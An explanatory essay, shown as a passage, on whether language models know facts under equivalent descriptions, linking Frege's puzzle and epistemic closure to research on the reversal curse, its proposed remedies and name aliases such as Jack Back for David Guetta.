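# Does a language model that knows a fact know it under every equivalent description?

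## Frege's puzzle and what it means for knowledge to carry over between descriptions

A large language model may answer a question about a person correctly when the question uses one of the person's names and wrongly when it uses another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, "What is David Guetta's occupation?" The model correctly answered "DJ". When they asked "What is Jack Back's occupation?", it answered "actor", although Jack Back is a pseudonym of David Guetta.

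The model arguably knows that Jack Back is a DJ, because it knows that Guetta is a DJ and Jack Back is Guetta. But it said Jack Back was an actor, which suggests that it doesn't know. This matters for measuring a model's truthfulness (the degree to which its statements are true), because the score depends on which name the test uses. It matters more for honesty (the degree to which a model's statements match its own beliefs). "Jack Back is an actor" is false whatever the model believes, but whether it is also dishonest depends on what the model believes about the man. The statement contradicts the model's beliefs if believing that Guetta is a DJ counts as believing that Jack Back is one. Otherwise, it may be an honest mistake.

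Philosophers have worked on the human version of this problem for more than a century without agreeing on a solution, but they have drawn distinctions that sort the cases fairly well.

### Hesperus, Phosphorus and Lois Lane

The German logician Gottlob Frege opened his essay "On Sense and Reference" (1892) with a puzzle about identity statements. Hesperus is an old name for the evening star and Phosphorus for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Yet if a name contributes nothing to a sentence except the thing it picks out, the two sentences have the same content, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn more from one than from the other. Frege said that the two sentences differ in "cognitive value."

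The other half of the puzzle concerns reports of what people believe. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* also uses, is Lois Lane, who works beside Clark Kent and admires Superman but has no idea that they are the same man. It seems true that Lois believes that Superman is strong, and false that she believes that Clark Kent is strong. But substitution, an ordinary rule of logic, leads from the true report to the false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* states the rule like this: given "t₁ = t₂" and a sentence containing t₁, infer the sentence with t₂ in its place. Since Istanbul is Constantinople and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, we can correctly infer that Constantinople does too. But since Superman is Clark Kent and Lois believes that Superman is strong, the same rule implies that Lois believes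 that Clark Kent is strong, which she would deny.

A context is opaque if replacing a name in it with another name for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. Some opaque contexts are easy to explain. "'Istanbul' has eight letters" is true but becomes false if we substitute "Constantinople", because the sentence is about the word, not the city. Belief reports are harder to explain, since "Lois believes that Superman can fly" does seem to be about the man. *Propositional attitude statements* (Taylor, 1998) uses the example of Hammurabi, the Babylonian king. It is tempting to conclude that "Hammurabi believed that … often rose in the evening", with a name for Venus in the gap, does not simply ascribe a property to the planet, although it appears to.

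Lois's ignorance of who Superman is explains her behaviour, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants, but it doesn't stop the rule from applying, because the rule has no premise about what she realises. The rule even implies that she realises that Superman is Clark Kent, since she surely realises that Superman is Superman, and the rule lets us replace the second "Superman" with "Clark Kent".

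Frege answered that a name has both a reference and a sense, which is a way of presenting the thing it refers to. He held that inside a belief report, a name refers to its sense. On this view, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to different things in the two reports about Lois, so the reports don't break the rule of substitution, which applies only to names that refer to the same thing.

The argument also assumes that we can infer what Lois believes from the sentences she accepts. Saul Kripke called the principle behind this inference disquotation: whoever sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Its converse is that whoever withholds acceptance does not believe it. People who test language models rely on much the same two principles, usually without naming them. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces the common practice to Petroni and colleagues,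 who in 2019 counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Testers generally also take a wrong completion to show that the model does not know the fact. By that standard, Pythia-12B knows that David Guetta is a DJ but does not know that Jack Back is one, even though, as in Lois's case, both names refer to the same person.

The word "competently" may not apply to Pythia-12B, however. Lois knows both names well and could say a good deal about Clark Kent, but Pythia-12B may have learned almost nothing about "Jack Back". If so, its answer "actor" is a guess, and a better comparison is with someone who hears a name for the first time.

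### Four closure conditions

The Guetta case casts doubt on a kind of closure. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* defines a set as closed under a relation when its members stand in that relation only to other members. The even numbers, for example, are closed under adding two. Knowledge is closed under a relation if whoever knows a fact also knows every fact that stands in that relation to it. Philosophers have mostly argued about closure under implication. For names and wordings, four narrower relations matter, and a believer's knowledge could be closed under one of them but not another.

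- Closure under coreferential names. Two expressions are coreferential if they pick out the same thing. If someone knows that *a* is F, and *a* is *b*, then they know that *b* is F, where "*a*" and "*b*" are both proper names. Guetta and Jack Back fall here.
- Closure under names and descriptions. If someone knows that *a* is F, and *a* is the G, then they know that the G is F, and likewise in the other direction. Whoever knows that Jupiter has moons knows that the largest planet in the solar system has moons.
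- Closure under restatement. If someone knows a fact in one wording, they know it in any other wording, including one that reverses the order of the things it relates. Whoever knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada knows that the capital of Canada is Ottawa.
- Closure under logical equivalence. If someone knows P, and logic alone guarantees that P and Q are true or false together, then they know Q. Whoever knows that the bank and the post office are not both open knows that at least one of them is not open.

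Names and descriptions need separate conditions because, according to Kripke, a proper name refers to the same thing in every possible situation, while most descriptions do not. When people say that Jupiter might never have formed, they mean that very planet. But if Jupiter had never formed, "the largest planet in the solar system" would have referred to a different planet. So "Jupiter has moons" and "the largest planet has moons" could have differed in truth, and someone who infers one from the other relies on a fact about how the solar system turned out. "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" could not have differed in truth, because both names refer to Venus, though it took observation to discover that they do.

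Restatement and logical equivalence require no such fact. Anyone who understands English can get from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" to its reversal, and getting from one sentence about the bank to the other takes only a little logic. The border between these two conditions is not very sharp, because a logician can define the converse of any relation R, which makes "*a* stands in R to *b*" and "*b* stands in the converse of R to *a*" logically equivalent by definition. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a change of wording can be trivial to recognize, while a logical equivalence can take a long proof to establish.

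Many reasonable expectations fall outside all four conditions. *Defining Knowledge* asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that Messi resides in Miami. A footballer probably lives in his club's city, but playing for the club does not entail living there, and a model that did not know Messi resides in Miami would violate none of these conditions.

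### When the identity is true and when the believer knows it

As stated, the conditions for names and for descriptions apply whenever *a* is *b*, or is the G, even if nobody is aware of it. This standard is demanding, and people often fail to meet it. Alspector-Kelly makes the parallel point about implication. On the simplest version of closure, if you know P, and P implies Q, then you know Q. But nobody would expect you to know Q if you had no idea that P implied it. The version that Alspector-Kelly calls classic also requires you to know that P implies Q.

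Writing K for "the believer knows that", the two versions for names are:

- bare version: if K(*a* is F), and *a* = *b*, then K(*b* is F);
- known-identity version: if K(*a* is F), and K(*a* = *b*), then K(*b* is F).

Lois is a counterexample to the bare version, but her case doesn't test the known-identity version, because she doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. Once someone tells her, she will presumably draw the conclusion. Only a believer who fails the known-identity version has both pieces of information and doesn't combine them. Failing only the bare version is ordinary ignorance, and it would be odd to call it a defect in a model's reasoning.

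The same contrast applies to the other conditions, but the believer needs different additional knowledge in each. For a description, the believer must also know that *a* is the G. For restatement, the believer must know that the two sentences state the same fact, which anyone who understands both presumably knows already. A failure under restatement is therefore hard to explain by ignorance, which is why it looks so strange. For logical equivalence, the believer must know the equivalence itself, which may be obvious or may be a theorem.

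Even the known-identity version can fail for people. Alspector-Kelly observes of the classic version that you could know P and know that P implies Q, yet not believe Q, or believe it only out of wishful thinking. Alspector-Kelly therefore uses a tighter principle, on which you know Q if you know P and believe Q because P implies it. This is probably the better principle for a theory of knowledge, but it is less useful for testing a model. It applies only once the believer has drawn the inference, and the tester wants to find out whether the model draws it.

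Some philosophers deny closure under implication outright. In Fred Dretske's example, a zoo visitor knows that the animal in the pen is a zebra but does not know that it is not a cleverly disguised mule, even though the first implies the second. This dispute has little bearing on the four conditions. The visitor's conclusion goes well beyond the evidence for the premise, which does not happen when only the name changes. Dretske and Robert Nozick, the two best-known philosophers to deny closure under implication, both accepted a form of closure under logical equivalence.

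To tell the two kinds of failure apart, a tester needs to ask whether *a* is F, whether *b* is F, and whether *a* is the same as *b*. Nishida and colleagues partly addressed the third question. They asked Pythia-12B yes-or-no questions, such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times, and mixed in false pairs made by changing a character or swapping in a similar but distinct entity. The model affirmed 33.4% of the true pairs and failed to reject 28.9% of the false ones, so its answers hardly depended on whether the identity held. When a change of name changes this model's answer, the first thing to suspect is therefore that it doesn't know the two names refer to the same thing. The Jack Back case is more likely to reflect missing information than a failure to combine two known facts.

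A model that did affirm the true pairs would be more interesting to study, but its "yes" would not quite settle what it knows. "Is Jack Back a pseudonym of David Guetta?" contains both names, so the model only has to confirm the link, whereas "What is Jack Back's occupation?" requires it to supply Guetta's name itself. A model could answer either question correctly and fail the other. Such cases are what defenders of fragmentation would expect, since they hold that a believer has several bodies of information, each available for some questions and not for others.

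### Coarse-grained and fine-grained content

So far we have treated "the fact that Hesperus is bright" and "the fact that Phosphorus is bright" as two facts that someone might know separately. Whether they are two facts depends on what a proposition is. A proposition is something true or false that a sentence can express and a person can believe, but philosophers disagree about how finely to divide propositions.

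On the coarse-grained account, two sentences have the same content if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. Many theorists, including Robert Stalnaker, have identified a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true. On this view, learning something means ruling out worlds. "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" are true in the same worlds, given that both names refer to Venus in every world. The two sentences therefore express the same proposition, so anyone who believes what one expresses also believes what the other expresses.

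On the fine-grained account, two sentences can be true in the same worlds but differ in content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a standard view that allows this, on which a proposition is a structure of concepts, much as a sentence is a structure of words. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" express different concepts of the same planet, two sentences that differ only in these names express different propositions, and a person can believe one without the other. Frege's theory of senses is a view of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) applies the term "hyperintensional" to any notion that distinguishes between contents true in all the same worlds.

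The choice affects what counts as a failure of closure. On Jaakko Hintikka's standard definition, someone knows A if A is true in every world compatible with what they know. If content is also coarse-grained, closure under coreferential names and under logical equivalence holds automatically, even in the bare version, because the two sentences express the same proposition. When Lois rejects "Clark Kent is strong", a defender of this account has to explain her mistake without saying that she fails to know the proposition, for instance by saying that she doesn't grasp which proposition the sentence expresses. On the fine-grained account, she lacks a belief. The two accounts agree about descriptions. "Jupiter has moons" and "the largest planet has moons" differ in content on both, because they are true in different sets of worlds.

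### Facts in weights, facts in context, and "belief"

A language model is a neural network, layers of simple units whose connections each carry a number, the weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how training sets these numbers. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next:

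P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Nobody enters facts one by one. If the training text often mentions David Guetta as a DJ, the adjustments make "DJ" a more likely continuation of sentences about David Guetta, which stores the information in the weights. But the adjustments are based on particular strings of words. They may also make "DJ" more likely after "Jack Back" if other texts have led the network to treat the names alike, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

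Information is in context if it appears in the prompt, the text given to the model. The model processes this text using attention, which updates each token's internal vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. This is how a model can work out that "it" refers to the class in "The student chose the class because it was easy". *Slot Machines* (2026) isolates the ability to use information in context with prompts that pair people with traits. Alice is the tall one in one prompt and Carol is in another, and the experimenters start the model's reply so that a name has to come next. The answer changes from prompt to prompt, so the weights cannot contain it. Millière and Buckner describe earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that models connect a thing with its attributes using vectors that act as tags, or "binding IDs".

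The Guetta questions tested knowledge stored in the model's weights. The prompts of Nishida and colleagues included fifteen solved questions about other kinds of fact, which could show the model the format but didn't state the answer. A tester can also combine knowledge from the prompt and the weights, by stating in the prompt that Jack Back is David Guetta and leaving the model to supply the occupation from its weights. That comes close to a direct test of the known-identity version, because the model is given the identity.

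A language model can be said to have beliefs in a thin sense, where a belief is a state that accounts for the model's answers and choices across many prompts, with no assumption about consciousness. This idea comes from interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) summarises interpretationism roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. Chalmers speaks of "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not presuppose a mind. Even a thermostat may have them, since it represents one temperature and aims at another. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs".

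Chalmers also suggests that standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would lie in the weights, and that active judgements would show up in the activations, the values that pass through the network as it processes a prompt. Activations depend on both the weights and the prompt, so an active judgement may draw on a fact from either.

Even this thin notion of belief can fail to apply. Saying that a model believes Guetta is a DJ is useful only if it helps predict what the model will write about his work in response to new prompts. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein raise this kind of doubt, taking the instability of models' outputs across prompts as evidence against stable states of belief. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of instability. Lois's answers also vary with the name, but she is a perfectly rational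 believer who lacks a fact. It is much harder to interpret a model as a rational believer if it affirms, in a single conversation, that Jack Back is David Guetta, that David Guetta is a DJ and has no other job, and that Jack Back is an actor.

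## A fact learned in one direction: the reversal curse

Language models can fail completely at closure under restatement, which looks like the easiest of the four conditions to meet because the believer only has to recognise a known fact in another wording. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could not supply A when a question contained only B.

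### Invented people and real celebrities

Berglund and colleagues invented people so that they could control what the models had learned. GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the researchers paired them at random. The training sentences always put the name first for thirty of these people and the description first for another thirty. Sentences about a third group used both orders, to show the models that such facts can be reversed. The researchers then fine-tuned (continued training) Llama-7B and GPT-3 models of four sizes on many paraphrases of these sentences and asked them questions in both directions.

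After training on the description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from a name only 0.1% of the time. For the name-first facts, the scores were 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. A model can score zero despite some partial learning, so the researchers also compared the probability that the model gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs. With only thirty names per run, they could have missed a very small effect, but they would have detected even moderate learning of the reversed facts.

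To test real facts, the researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave GPT-4 the parent's name from each pair and asked for the child. GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. It named the child in only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so comparing it with the 79% understates the gap.

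GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Still, the celebrity test is weaker evidence about how models learn, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. It probably contained a lot about Tom Cruise and very little that mentioned his mother first.

GPT-3 models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave them three worked examples, then a sentence about an invented person in one order, and asked for it in the other. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. Closure under restatement therefore held for information in context but not for information in the weights.

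### Reversal in newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact relates two things. A direct question asks for the one the article mentions second, and a reverse question asks for the one it mentions first. To check that a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the missing item and asked for that item. They then measured recall among the facts that passed.

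When GPT-5 answered immediately, it recalled 82.9% of these facts if the question was direct and 74% if it was reversed. Twelve of the thirteen models did worse on the reversed questions. When GPT-5 could generate intermediate text before answering ("thinking"), the gap shrank from about nine points to two.

This is a much milder failure than GPT-4's, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 infers the reverse of what it learns, because facts from Wikipedia appear all over the web, often in both orders, and the model may have learned each direction from separate sentences. Ruling this out requires control over the training text.

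Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, had that control. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B, a small reasoning-oriented model, on parent-child facts stated in only one order. When trained from parent to child, the model scored 99% in that direction and 3% in reverse; when trained from child to parent, it scored 100% and 1%. So a recent model can still fail to reverse a newly learned fact, and the largest models' better scores on familiar facts may be due in good part to training text that contains both orders.

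### Why training on "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

Let A be "Daphne Barrington" and B be "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Two conditional probabilities matter here:

- the forward one, P(B | "A is"), which is the probability that the description follows the name;
- the reverse one, P(A | "B is"), which is the probability that the name follows the description.

Raising the probability that a language model completes "A is" with B need not raise the probability that it completes "B is" with A. Under Bayes's rule, P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B), the two conditional probabilities rise and fall together if P(A) and P(B) stay fixed, but only when A and B are the same two events on both sides. A language model's probabilities are for which words come next in a string, and "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings. A model can therefore give the correct ending of the first a high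 probability and the correct ending of the second a low one without breaking any law of probability.

Next-token training on "A is B" minimises a loss that is a sum of three terms:

−log P(A) − log P("is" | A) − log P(B | "A is")

Each term rewards the model for predicting some words from the words before them. The first makes the name more likely at the start of a text, and the last makes the description more likely after the name. No term rewards the model for predicting the name from the description.

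Whether the reverse probability rises anyway depends on how the network stores what it learns. Jeon and colleagues work this out for a network with a single layer, building on a 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues. Simplify further, so that A and B are single tokens and the training text is just "AB". All the network's knowledge then sits in a table Y, where the entry Y(B, A) measures how strongly seeing A supports B as the next token. The two probabilities are

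P(B | A) = exp Y(B, A) / Σ exp Y(C, A)

P(A | B) = exp Y(A, B) / Σ exp Y(C, B)

where each sum runs over every token C in the vocabulary. The forward probability uses only the column of the table for A, and the reverse probability uses only the column for B. Training on "AB" raises Y(B, A) and lowers the other entries in A's column. It leaves B's column alone, because B never appears as the token from which the network predicts. If the table starts out full of zeros, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, which is a blind guess.

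The proof does not carry over to real models because they have many layers that share weights across facts, so training on one order could in principle help with the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest why it usually doesn't. An update may change the model's internal representation of A to include information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would make sense, but this isn't rewarded in training because the loss does not depend on how the model would answer a later question about B. *DiffER* (2026) cites a related explanation from work on how these networks store facts. Some layers work like a dictionary, in which a key leads to its value but the value does not lead back to the key.

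### Multiple choice and the habit of starting from names

A model that cannot produce the name may still recognise it. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned several open models on Berglund's invented people and tested them with open questions and with multiple-choice questions that had four options. The scores of Llama 3 8B, in per cent, are typical:

| Order in training | Open question, name given | Open question, description given | Multiple choice, name given | Multiple choice, description given |
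|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

In the first row, the model almost never produces the name from the description, but picks the right name from a list 78.3% of the time. The second row is stranger because the model usually produces the name from the description alone, but scores close to chance when choosing it from four options.

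Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to a bias towards recalling facts from names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually had a name as its subject, even when the question gave a description. This works if the training sentences put the name first, because the model can recall the description that goes with each name on the list. If they put the description first, the model can't recall it from the name. One model had learned from description-first sentences that Uriah Hawthorne composed an underwater symphony. Given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton. Longer training didn't remove the bias, and training on multiple-choice questions about other invented people helped only with questions about those people.

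Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions are no harder than direct ones in multiple choice. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a model that stored only the association from name to description could pass the same test by checking each name against the description. Success in multiple choice therefore shows that the information is in the weights in some form, but not that the model has stored an association from description to name.

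Thinking may help for the same reason. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning improves answers to simple factual questions mostly by helping the model recall stored facts, and that the reasoning text often includes facts on related topics. One of Calderon's examples asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that cannot recall the band from the club might write down a few likely bands, in effect giving itself a multiple-choice question, and then recognise the right one.

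### One entity, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to how a network represents the things that facts are about. They first trained standard transformers, the usual architecture for language models, on artificial facts in which each person or relation was a single symbol with its own trainable vector. Many of the facts appeared in both directions, so the networks could learn which relations were the reverse of each other. The networks saw the remaining facts in only one direction but reversed them well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

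Wang and Sun then replaced each person's symbol with a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and used each token in other people's names too. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%. The failure therefore seems to begin when the network has to build its own representation of a person from words.

One proposal is that the reversal curse has two causes. The first is inconsistency: the network represents a person one way in its lower layers, when it processes the name, and another way in its upper layers, when it is about to produce the name, and it fails to connect the two. The second is entanglement: people with similar names activate overlapping parts of the network, so an update about one also changes the representation of the other. A redesigned network that predicts representations of people instead of words did learn to reverse facts. It did worse as more people shared parts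 of their names, which supports the second cause. However, its designers had to specify where in the text each person's representation would be, so the result is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical fix.

### What the remedies change

The most direct remedy is to train on reversed text as well. *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025) describes work by Golovneva and colleagues, who cut sentences into chunks and trained models on the chunks in reverse order. Because this training presents facts in both directions, it can't show that a model can infer one direction from the other.

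Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to break the curse without reversed training data. They added an "identity bridge" of trivial statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They prove that training a one-layer network on these statements along with "Alice's husband is Bob" makes it answer "Alice" when asked for Bob's wife. The proof relies on the known tendency of this kind of training to find the simplest table that fits the data, in a precise mathematical sense. Once the table links Alice to Bob and each name to itself, the simplest way to complete it also links Bob to Alice. The proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", so in a sense the converse relationship is built into the network from the start.

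The plain version of the trivial statement failed in a real model, Llama-3.2-1B, so the researchers reworded it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". With this wording and the original facts repeated six times, accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers and only 10% when they were three tokens long.

The new wording does more than the old one because, together with "Alice's husband is Bob", it yields "The wife of Bob is Alice" by a single substitution. With this remedy, the model has to replace a description with a name instead of reversing the fact. The remedy also trains the model to produce "Alice" after the words "the wife of", though never after "the wife of Bob".

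Another approach is to train a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Given "A is B", it may be trained to fill the blank in "___ is B" with A. Jeon and colleagues show that in one layer this training raises Y(A, B), the entry that next-token training leaves unchanged. The reversed question "B is ___" uses the same entry, as long as word order affects only how strongly the blank attends to B. In their comparison, the 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model LLaDA scored 76.7% in the trained direction, from parent to child, and 48.3% in reverse, while Qwen-3.5-4B scored 99% and 3%.

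It would be easy to conclude that masked training gives a model a single fact that it can read from either end. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this idea and found little support for it. They compared three kinds of training:

- ordinary next-token prediction;
- masked training, in which the model sees both sides of the blank;
- a hybrid for next-token models, in which a sentence with a blank comes first and the complete sentence follows, and the model has to predict the complete one.

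Their data included artificial facts about 1,000 entities, comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and Berglund's invented celebrities. Many facts appeared in both directions during training, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but the test facts appeared in only one. Ordinary training scored near 0% on the reversed test facts. Masked training scored 100% on the artificial facts, 60.2% on the nonsense comparisons and 86.4% on the celebrities. The hybrid scored 99.5%, 16.7% and 45.0% on the same three sets.

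The researchers then repeated the training without ever blanking out the source entity (the A in "A is B"), although they still blanked out B and the relation. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three sets. Seeing the words on both sides is therefore not enough, and training must sometimes require the model to produce A from B, as a reversed question does. For the masked models, even this was not enough on the artificial facts, where only training that blanked out both A and B worked reliably.

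To see what the successful models had stored, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared each model's internal state just before it answered a forward question with its state just before it answered the reversed one. The two states were far apart. In the hybrid models, the difference between the states for a fact and its reverse looked like the difference between the states for unrelated facts, and a simple classifier could not tell the two kinds of difference apart. In the masked models, the classifier mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same source entity. The researchers conclude that the models probably store a separate entry for each direction rather than one shared fact.

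This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A network about to output "Daphne Barrington" should differ somewhat from one about to name a film's director, even if both draw on one record stored elsewhere. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so Coda-Forno and colleagues say that a more complicated link between the two directions remains possible. Their conclusion still fits the one-layer theory, in which "___ is B" and "B is ___" share an entry because A completes both, while "A is ___" uses a different entry.

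A model need not store the two directions of a fact separately. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained small transformers from scratch on the relations within 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was, though a model could infer these from the statements about sons, daughters and spouses. With enough weight decay, a penalty on large weights, some models supplied the missing relations almost perfectly, while others trained in the same way failed.

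In a successful model, Kim and colleagues could describe each relation by a matrix M that scores a pair of people s and o as sᵀMo. Swapping the two people corresponds to transposing the matrix, so the transposed matrix for "husband" also picked out wives. This is close to what a single fact shared by both directions would look like. Editing a fact in these models also changed its reverse. But these models were trained only on eight family relations, and nobody has shown that large models trained on ordinary text organise their facts this way.

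### Identities, converses and Frege

Frege's difference in sense doesn't explain the reversal curse, although the curse resembles the case of Hesperus and Phosphorus in involving an identity and a believer who seems to grasp only part of it. Identity is symmetric: if *a* is *b*, then *b* is *a*. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and its reversal contain the same two expressions, so they present the same woman in the same two ways. A difference in sense explains why it was news that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but not how someone could know this and still have to find out that Phosphorus is Hesperus. Lois Lane doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, whereas the fine-tuned models had been trained on the identity in thirty paraphrases.

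A follower of Frege could reply that each test question contains only one of the two expressions. "Who is Daphne Barrington?" presents her by name, and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" presents her by description, so the questions may call up different information. That is true, but a person who knows the identity can use it to get from either expression to the other. The difference in presentation explains the model's failure only if we add that the model can use the identity in just one direction, and that limit is then the explanation.

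Wang and Sun's first cause is closer to a real Frege puzzle. Kripke imagined a man who hears of Paderewski the pianist and, separately, of Paderewski the statesman, and does not realise that they are the same person. The man has one name but two ways of thinking of the person it names. A network is in a somewhat similar position if it represents Daphne Barrington differently when it reads her name and when it is about to produce it, and does not connect the two representations. The difference would then be inside the network, since the name is the same in both cases.

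Many so-called reversals involve a relation between two different things rather than an identity. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" relates two people, and being someone's mother is not symmetric. Reversing the sentence therefore requires replacing "mother of" with its converse, "has as mother". "Son of" is not quite the same as that converse, because Pfeiffer being Cruise's mother implies that he is her child, but not that he is her son. A mother may also have several children, so the reversed question can have several correct answers. Berglund and colleagues allowed for this by asking for any child and taking ten samples.

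A model could thus fail on parents and children because it handles the converse badly, even if it stores facts without any direction. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) tested for this by putting the relevant sentence in the prompt and asking five small open models which of three relations one person had to the other. The scores were often poor. On one set of sentences, Qwen2.5-7B scored below 3% in both directions, much worse than guessing.

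Scores so far below chance suggest a misunderstanding more than a lack of knowledge. The answer key gives "child" as the relation from Aage Bohr to his father Niels, presumably because Aage is the child of Niels. But some of the study's prompts define "child" to mean that the first person *has* the second as a child, which would make "father" the right answer. A model that consistently read the question this way would get almost everything wrong. The study is more useful as an illustration of how easily people and models can misread the direction of a relation than as a measure of what the models understand.

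The invented people are a clearer test, because each description fits exactly one person. Even so, *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that the symmetry of identity belongs to logic and that sentences of natural language are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" and its reversal mean different things. It may therefore be reasonable for a model trained on ordinary text not to infer "B is A" from "A is B" in general. "Guetta is a DJ", for example, does not imply "A DJ is Guetta". This helps explain why the models don't learn a general rule of reversal, but their failure on the invented people is still an error. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a film, "Daphne Barrington" is the right answer to the question of who directed it, even if the two orders differ in emphasis.

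### Two retrieval tasks, for people too

Perhaps the forward and reverse questions should be treated as tests of different abilities, since producing B from A and producing A from B are different retrieval tasks. People are not equally good at both either. A language learner may understand a foreign word at once when reading but be unable to recall it when writing. Berglund and colleagues note that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and cite a 1995 study by Li and Lewandowsky in which changes to the visual and spatial features of study material affected backward recall but not forward recall. Calderon and colleagues compare their results with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are sure they know a word, and are normally credited with knowing it, even though they need time and effort to produce it.

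The comparison with people fits GPT-5 rather well. The model is somewhat worse in reverse, but it can identify the answer when shown it and mostly closes the gap when it can reason first. The comparison fits the fine-tuned models less well. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as a drop from 96.7% to 0.1%. The alphabet is also a poor parallel, because reciting it backwards means reproducing a sequence rather than restating a fact. A person who has just read thirty times that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film could normally say who directed it.

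The objection does refute one common inference, that a model which fails to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has no information in its weights about who Tom Cruise's mother is. GPT-4 answers the forward question correctly, so its weights do contain this information. Its failure on the reverse question shows that it cannot use the information when the question starts from Pfeiffer. Someone who asks only that question gets the same result as if the model had never learned the fact.

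## One thing under two names: aliases, abbreviations and drug names

Unlike reversal, which reorders a fact's parts, an alias changes only a name. For example, "Jack Back" can replace "David Guetta" in an otherwise identical question. Frege used the same kind of case, and it tests closure under coreferential names, meaning that a model that knows a fact under one name also knows it under any other name for the same thing. The Jack Back question comes from RedirectQA, a dataset that Nishida and colleagues built to measure how often changing only the name changes whether a model gets a fact right.

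### Aliases from Wikipedia

Wikipedia redirects "NYT" to its article on The New York Times. Many redirects carry a label that gives the reason, such as "from initialisms" or "from birth names". Nishida and colleagues chose 33 labels that mark a real difference in naming. They excluded labels such as "from books", because these redirects may connect two different things, such as a book and its author.

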